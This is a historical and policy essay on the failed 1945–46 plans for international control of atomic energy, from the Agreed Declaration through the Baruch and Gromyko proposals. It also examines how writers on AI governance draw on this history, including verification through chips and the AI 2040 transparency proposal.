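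The Joint Chiefs had already pointed out that the United Nations probably could not punish a great power that could veto the decision. But Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, and states could threaten war without the Council's permission. If so, Baruch's fight over the veto was of little practical use to Washington. Moscow, however, was usually outvoted at the United Nations, and the veto was its main protection there.

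Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. Governments would ban atomic weapons by treaty and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply, would arrange exchanges of atomic information and see that states kept the treaty. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets argued that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946) reported that Soviet newspapers quoted most of Gromyko's speech before describing Baruch's plan.

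Both men accepted the abolition of atomic weapons as a goal, but they disagreed about who would take the first risk. Imagining that each plan broke down after its first step makes this difference clearer.

| Plan | The United States gives up first | The Soviet Union gives up first | If it stops there, the United States has lost | If it stops there, the Soviet Union has lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
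| Agreed Declaration | Basic science, much of it already in print | Similar openness in its own science | Very little | Some secrecy about its laboratories |
| Acheson–Lilienthal | Technical information for negotiators, then control of its uranium | Control of its uranium, once the Authority exists | Part of its scientific lead | Secrecy about its ore, and perhaps the ore itself |
| Baruch | Little beyond information and a survey of its ore | A survey of its ore | Almost nothing, since it keeps its bombs and plants | Secrecy about its ore, with no American disarmament in return |
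| Gromyko | All its bombs | The right to make bombs | Its ready weapons, though not the ability to build more | Almost nothing, unless inspectors have found its secret programme |

The survey would have favored the United States. It would have covered American deposits as well as Soviet ones, but the Americans got much of their uranium from the Belgian Congo and had little at home to hide. The Soviets would have revealed to a hostile power how much ore they had and where it was. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have abandoned the process early and lost almost nothing.

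Gromyko's plan had the same fault in reverse, because the United States would have given up its only finished weapons in exchange for a promise that it could not yet check. Destroying them would not have left it defenceless, since it had fewer than twenty bombs even in 1947 and could have replaced them as long as it kept its plants.

By this point both sides had moved away from the declaration. Baruch kept its staging, partly because the Senate insisted. According to a US State Department record of a meeting, he said that Vandenberg and Tom Connally, a leading Democrat, had been "most emphatic" about staging. But he placed a Soviet disclosure near the start, where the three leaders had put scientific exchange. Gromyko dropped staging almost entirely, and his committee on information would have shared atomic knowledge before the safeguards were proven to work.

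### From scientists' talks to a vote

The commission made most progress when it avoided this argument. At the end of July one of its committees asked the members' scientific advisers whether effective control was possible at all. The advisers met almost daily in August and reported that nothing in the available science suggested effective control was technologically unfeasible. They declined to discuss whether it was politically feasible. The Soviet member voted for the report on 26 September with the reservation that it rested on "limited and incomplete" information. The reservation was reasonable, because the Americans were withholding industrial know-how until safeguards existed, and the scientists therefore had to judge the safeguards without full knowledge of the plants.

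In October the committee began examining each step in the production of atomic energy, from the mine to the reactor, to look for safeguards. It completed a draft in December. By then Baruch wanted a decision. The membership of the Security Council, and therefore of the commission, would change at the end of the year, and the commission had resolved in November to report before then.

On 5 December Baruch submitted the findings and recommendations he wanted in the report, and Gromyko cabled them to Moscow (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). They included the disposal of existing bombs and a gradual transition laid down by treaty. The commission itself would decide when each stage was complete, a question the declaration had left open. In theory this took the decision away from the United States, but the commission decided by majority, and the Soviet Union could usually count on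 only one other vote, Poland's.

The commission approved the principles of Baruch's text on 20 December, and Gromyko then refused to take part in discussing the draft. The other members still disagreed about some of the wording on the veto. According to *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*, Poland stalled at the last meeting, and the Australians suggested that the two objectors abstain and mark the passages they disliked. After lunch the Americans pressed for a vote.

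The UNAEC adopted its report on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to Kihss (1946), who reported that day from Lake Success, the United Nations' temporary home, in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) mistakenly dates the vote to 31 December, which is the date on the report and the day the commission sent it to the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place the vote in the Security Council. The UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) shows the report on the Council's agenda the following February, and in March the Council merely asked for a second report. The Soviet Union did not formally veto the plan in 1946 and did not need to, because everyone knew that it could.

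### Why control failed

One explanation is that the American terms were to blame. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to open up its territory and give up its veto on punishment while the United States kept making bombs, and he forced a vote that he knew Moscow would not support. It is hard to see why any Soviet leader would have accepted. Baruch did promise to eliminate the American stockpile eventually, but the Soviets would have had to rely on that promise through all the earlier stages.

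The weakness of this explanation is that Stalin had ordered his crash programme three months before the declaration and ten months before Baruch spoke. The Carnegie Endowment gives this early start more weight, arguing that a leader close to having a bomb would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty. That exaggerates how close he was, since the first Soviet test was more than two and a half years away. The programme clearly did not begin as a response to Baruch, but its early start does not prove that Stalin would have refused every possible bargain, because a government can build a weapon and negotiate over it at the same time.

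Papers from Stalin's files show that in October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, complained to Moscow that the delegation's "passive defense" made it look opposed to any verification. On 7 November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for omitting international control. He suggested adding permanent control and special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved two days later. This went further than Gromyko had in June, but it may not have been a real concession. Both Skobeltsyn and Molotov were worried about how the Soviet position looked, and inspection under the Council might have remained subject to the veto. The Wilson Center's essay concludes that the cables show careful attention to the negotiations, but not a belief that agreement was possible or even desirable. A Soviet directive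 drafted in November 1948 still rejected production quotas unless they came with a ban on atomic weapons.

Mistrust is harder to treat as a separate cause, because it explains why each side wanted the other to go first. It affected even modest contacts. In April 1946 the American embassy in Moscow advised that a joint conference of scientists might give the Soviets more than Washington intended, because American scientists would arrive full of "high-minded altruism" (telegram, US State Department records, 1946). The Joint Chiefs doubted that any great power would trust reports from foreign inspectors, and they also disliked the idea of foreigners inside American plants.

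Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was overdetermined, meaning that removing any one cause would not have prevented it. They cite conflicting interests around the world and growing mistrust, and argue that by the middle of 1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. This explanation fits the evidence better than any single cause. Gentler terms from Baruch would have deprived the Soviets of a good excuse, but probably would not have stopped their bomb programme. Even if Stalin had been willing to stop, the American government would not have disarmed first. The conclusion is strongest for the ambitious plans of 1946, which required one side to give up its weapons and the other to open its territory. Nobody tried the declaration's first stage, an exchange of scientists, on its own.

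Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Gromyko had to explain his own part in the failure, so his recollection deserves some caution, but it matches what the two governments did in 1946. The United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, while the commission was meeting, and Soviet physicists started their first reactor on 25 December, five days before the vote.

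## How do writers on AI governance use this history, and does it support them?

People who want international rules for AI often cite the Baruch Plan or the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, both from 1946, but seldom the Agreed Declaration of November 1945. Even Zaidi and Dafoe's study, at more than seventy pages, omits the declaration from its list of main proposals and its table of key dates. The list goes straight from Bush's plan to the State Department's December draft. The declaration appears only in one line of a longer timeline, as the "Three Nation Declaration".

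Zaidi and Dafoe discuss what Truman promised in late 1945 without naming the declaration. They write that domestic pressure made him accept the principle of international control before Byrnes had tried to get concessions from Moscow in return. They also cite the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who thought Truman lost a bargaining advantage as a result. The loss was probably small, because Truman still had the bombs, the plants and the know-how, which Moscow wanted far more than his agreement to the principle.

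Campaigners admire the Baruch Plan for its ambition. Guerreschi, who heads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, wants the United States and China to sign a treaty inspired by it. *Cold War to Code War* (2024), a post by the campaign group ControlAI, draws lessons from both the plan and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which Washington and Moscow agreed limits on missiles in the 1970s. Other writers start later, as The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) does with President Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations in December 1953, when the American nuclear monopoly was already over.

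### What Hatz found in 43 works

The best guide to the academic literature is Hatz's (2025) review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy papers, and followed up their references. The review includes works that are mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. It excludes those that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely, make no recommendations, or only propose extending existing law to particular uses such as AI weapons.

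Hatz sorts historical precedents into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The first area covers the 1940s. More recent authors tend to prefer later precedents, such as arms-control treaties and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957 and inspects civil nuclear plants.

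Critics often object that AI and atomic energy are too different to compare. Hatz replies that writers use the comparison in three ways that do not require close similarity. Some borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from seeking dominance because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. Some look for mistakes to avoid. Others cite the radical plans of the 1940s to show that governments once took such ideas seriously.

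The reply works well for concepts but less well for warnings. A plan's failure in 1946 is a warning about AI only if the causes of that failure are present again, which is a claim about similarity. When an author concludes that the IAEA would be a poor model because software is hard to inspect, the conclusion rests mostly on facts about software rather than on the history. Hatz's selection also favors the analogy, because people who think it useless are unlikely to write a detailed nuclear case study, though Hatz does discuss their objections.

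### Did the shock make radical plans possible?

In 2021, before chatbots had made AI an everyday political subject, Zaidi and Dafoe argued that a spectacular new technology and a sense of crisis in world affairs can together lead governments to adopt proposals that would normally look naive. They think the Acheson–Lilienthal Report gained support because people feared the bomb, had just lived through a terrible war, welcomed new international institutions and respected the scientists who campaigned for control.

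The history of Bush's plan allows a rough comparison of its prospects before and after Hiroshima. An early version that he and Conant wrote in September 1944 never reached Roosevelt. Fourteen months later, Truman, Attlee and King signed a declaration that borrowed much of Bush's thinking. The end of the war and Roosevelt's death may also have mattered, but it is hard to imagine the declaration without Hiroshima.

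The shock did much less to change what governments were willing to give up. Truman, Attlee and King offered to share immediately only science that was largely in print. Within a month, senators protested that Byrnes might offer too much, and by August 1946 Congress had tightened the terms for sharing know-how. The public was also reluctant. In surveys that Zaidi and Dafoe cite, most Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb in September 1945, although 90 percent thought the country could not keep it for long. In October, 67 percent wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 percent supported control through the Security Council.

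Zaidi and Dafoe themselves call the support tenuous and sometimes cynical. They also suggest looking for officials who are about to leave office, since Stimson presented his plan just before he retired and had little to lose. Such officials, however, will not be in office to see the plan through. Stimson's successor supported him, but Byrnes ran the negotiations.

### Does a fair offer work better?

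According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They infer that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

Criticism of the plan in 1946 fits this well. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked in its first detailed attack on the plan why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process. Henry Wallace, who was Truman's Secretary of Commerce until Truman asked him to resign that September, made much the same complaint. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic progress and of its ore, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

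But a fairer offer might have failed too, because Stalin had started his crash programme long before he saw Baruch's terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 also fits the general rule poorly. It openly locks in an advantage by letting five countries keep nuclear weapons while every other member renounces them, yet almost every country has joined. Boudreaux and colleagues explain that the treaty became possible once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

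That suggests a narrower lesson than theirs. A leading country may be able to lock in its advantage over countries that do not expect to catch up, or that get something else in return, but probably not over a rival that expects to catch up soon. Stalin expected to do so, and China might expect to do so in AI. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until they share some idea of what stability would look like.

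### One authority or several small agreements?

Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) want to revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control, according to Hatz. They admit that countries would lose much of their sovereignty and that there is no modern precedent, but argue that emerging technologies may need control on this scale.

The precedent is weaker than it can seem. Hatz writes that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who appealed to Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944, also proposed handing the technology to an international organisation. Zaidi and Dafoe find no such detail in his memorandum, which did not explain how control would operate. Nobody set up the Atomic Development Authority, so we cannot learn from its history whether it would have worked.

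The consultants argued that inspection becomes easier when any mine outside the Authority is a violation, and this point is more useful than the precedent. A similar rule for AI could ban large data centers outside an international register. But in 1946 there was hardly any civil atomic industry for an authority to take over, whereas AI companies and their customers already depend on such data centers. Emery-Xu and colleagues also offer a less drastic scheme, "NPT+", which would allow a limited spread of advanced AI, set norms for its use and share the benefits.

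Some recent essays prefer modest agreements. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a targeted agency may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly, and mentions the IAEA's partial measures. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) go further in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, arguing that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. ControlAI would begin with shared technical standards, shared code and outside audits, and build up to an ambitious international body. This resembles the declaration's idea of working in stages, though ControlAI takes it from SALT.

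The IAEA was created and the Atomic Development Authority was not, so smaller agreements are easier to get. Whether they work better depends on the aim. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, nuclear arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, two years after the IAEA began work. The agency was never meant to stop the superpowers from arming, though that had been the main purpose of international control. An AI agreement modelled on the IAEA might help keep dangerous systems away from smaller countries but still leave the United States and China racing each other.

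ControlAI also calls the surrender of sovereignty in arms control "largely symbolic", but for Stalin it would have been a serious military risk. Inspectors who located Soviet mines and plants would have given American bombers a list of targets, at a time when some American generals favored preventive war. SALT avoided part of this problem because each side could watch the other's missiles by satellite. In 1945 the Americans could have checked on Soviet plants only by sending inspectors.

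Signore Galilei thinks that a few small changes to history could have spared the world much of the danger. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that better policymaking would probably not have been enough, and that international control needed radically different circumstances, such as a more accommodating Soviet leadership or equal military power on both sides. Their view fits the events of 1946 better, although they warn that this is a single case and that historians know less about the Soviet side.

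### Would know-how for safeguards work with AI?

The bargain in the declaration could work only if the three governments controlled the know-how, other countries wanted it, and someone could check what those countries did with it. All of these conditions are harder to meet with AI.

In 1945 the American government owned the plants and decided who saw the designs. Private companies now develop most advanced AI, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, so a president would first have to make them give up trade secrets. Governments can compel disclosure, however, and some of the companies' staff want government action. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

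Many AI methods are already public, which leaves less to trade. The companies still guard their newest algorithms, but probably no one could keep these secret long enough to bargain with them. The Smyth report illustrates the difficulty. Groves supported publishing it, partly to mark out what people could safely discuss, and thought it would be of little use to the Soviets. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned an unexpected "poisoning" of the reactors at Hanford, where a by-product absorbed neutrons and stalled the chain reaction. Groves cut the passage from the second edition, but Soviet readers found it by comparing the two. Hatz cites Ord (2022), who thinks key ideas would leak from an AI project even with security as tight as at Los Alamos.

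Verification is probably the hardest part. Inspectors can look for uranium by its radiation, but anyone can copy software and hide it. Several authors reply that governments should monitor AI chips instead. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue that governments can control advanced chips because the chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Baker (2023) studied nuclear verification and concluded that the problems of verifying AI could shrink to a level that arms controllers have handled before, if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments prepare the methods in time. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a dedicated project to develop such methods, including regulatory controls built into the chips.

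Sastry and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. And if somebody releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, others can copy and use the model without repeating the training. The atomic case has no close equivalent to this kind of copying.

The events of 1945 support Baker's condition about preparing in time well. Truman, Attlee and King promised to share know-how in return for safeguards that nobody had designed, and thirteen months later the UNAEC was still voting on general principles. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, which would at least start the technical work before a deal depended on it.

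Hatz found that many authors note AI has had no Hiroshima to create a consensus about the danger. A lesser shock might be enough. *Total Research Transparency Would Be Nice*, a commentary on a 2026 proposal, describes how demand for a deal might grow out of anxiety about jobs and more alarms like the one over Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Hiroshima frightened people into supporting control, but it also convinced some American officials that they held "the winning weapon". A disaster that demonstrated AI's power could likewise make governments want more of it.

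Civil and military uses of AI are even harder to separate than those of atomic energy were in 1945, since the same chips, and often the same model, can serve both. Applied to AI, the reasoning behind paragraph 6 would require governments to withhold the know-how of an entire industry. Withholding it did little economic harm when nobody sold atomic power, but AI is already in use across the economy. Hickey (2024), another of Hatz's authors, draws on a 1987 missile treaty to argue that developers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. This would help if it can be done. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had similar hopes for denatured fuel, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that other scientists, and Groves, criticised them for it soon after the report came out.

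### Publishing the research first

AI 2040's *Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, almost reverses the declaration's bargain. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) and delay it until 2040. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure. The whole world then pauses new training runs, with some way of verifying that the declared computers only run existing models. Under the final deal, reached after a long negotiation, AI companies publish nearly all their research.

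Under the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, companies would train new models only in special data centers, which would log their code and experiments. Anyone could ask to see the logs, and whatever they received would become public. The weights would stay secret, and a limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would make them hard to steal. American and Chinese auditors would check that the logs were complete.

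The 1945 declaration offered know-how as a reward for accepting safeguards, whereas this proposal makes published research one of the safeguards. Thousands of outsiders could search the logs for violations that a few auditors might miss. Publication should also weaken the motive to race, since a company that found a better algorithm would have to share it with its competitors at once.

The plan compares this arrangement with three stricter ones, and gives rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

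| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Share of algorithms leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a secure site, with edited reports for outsiders | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or communicate with the outside | About 14% |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody, since there is none to see | Not applicable |

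The figures are guesses by writers who say they are not security experts, but the reasoning behind the middle two rows is sound. People can memorise an algorithm and take it home, just as inspectors in 1945 could not have checked what an engineer remembered. The writers conclude that near-perfect secrecy is incredibly difficult. They would rather slow the discovery of new algorithms than contain them, and they accept that covert projects would learn some of what the companies publish.

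Sharing so much would also be politically difficult. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that China would like the plan because it offers access to algorithms and time to catch up, and that Washington would probably reject it for the same reasons. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* itself predicts opposition from leading companies and much of the American executive branch. Congress's reaction in 1946 makes that prediction plausible, and a lead in AI may be worth even more than a lead in bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, but they see no obvious point at which more powerful AI stops being useful.

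Another critic objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that *Plan A* describes in great detail how to make computing visible but has no procedures for making decisions. The declaration had the same gap, since it named nobody to judge the safeguards. Two governments that could see all of each other's AI research would still have to agree on which systems were too dangerous to build and how to handle disagreements.
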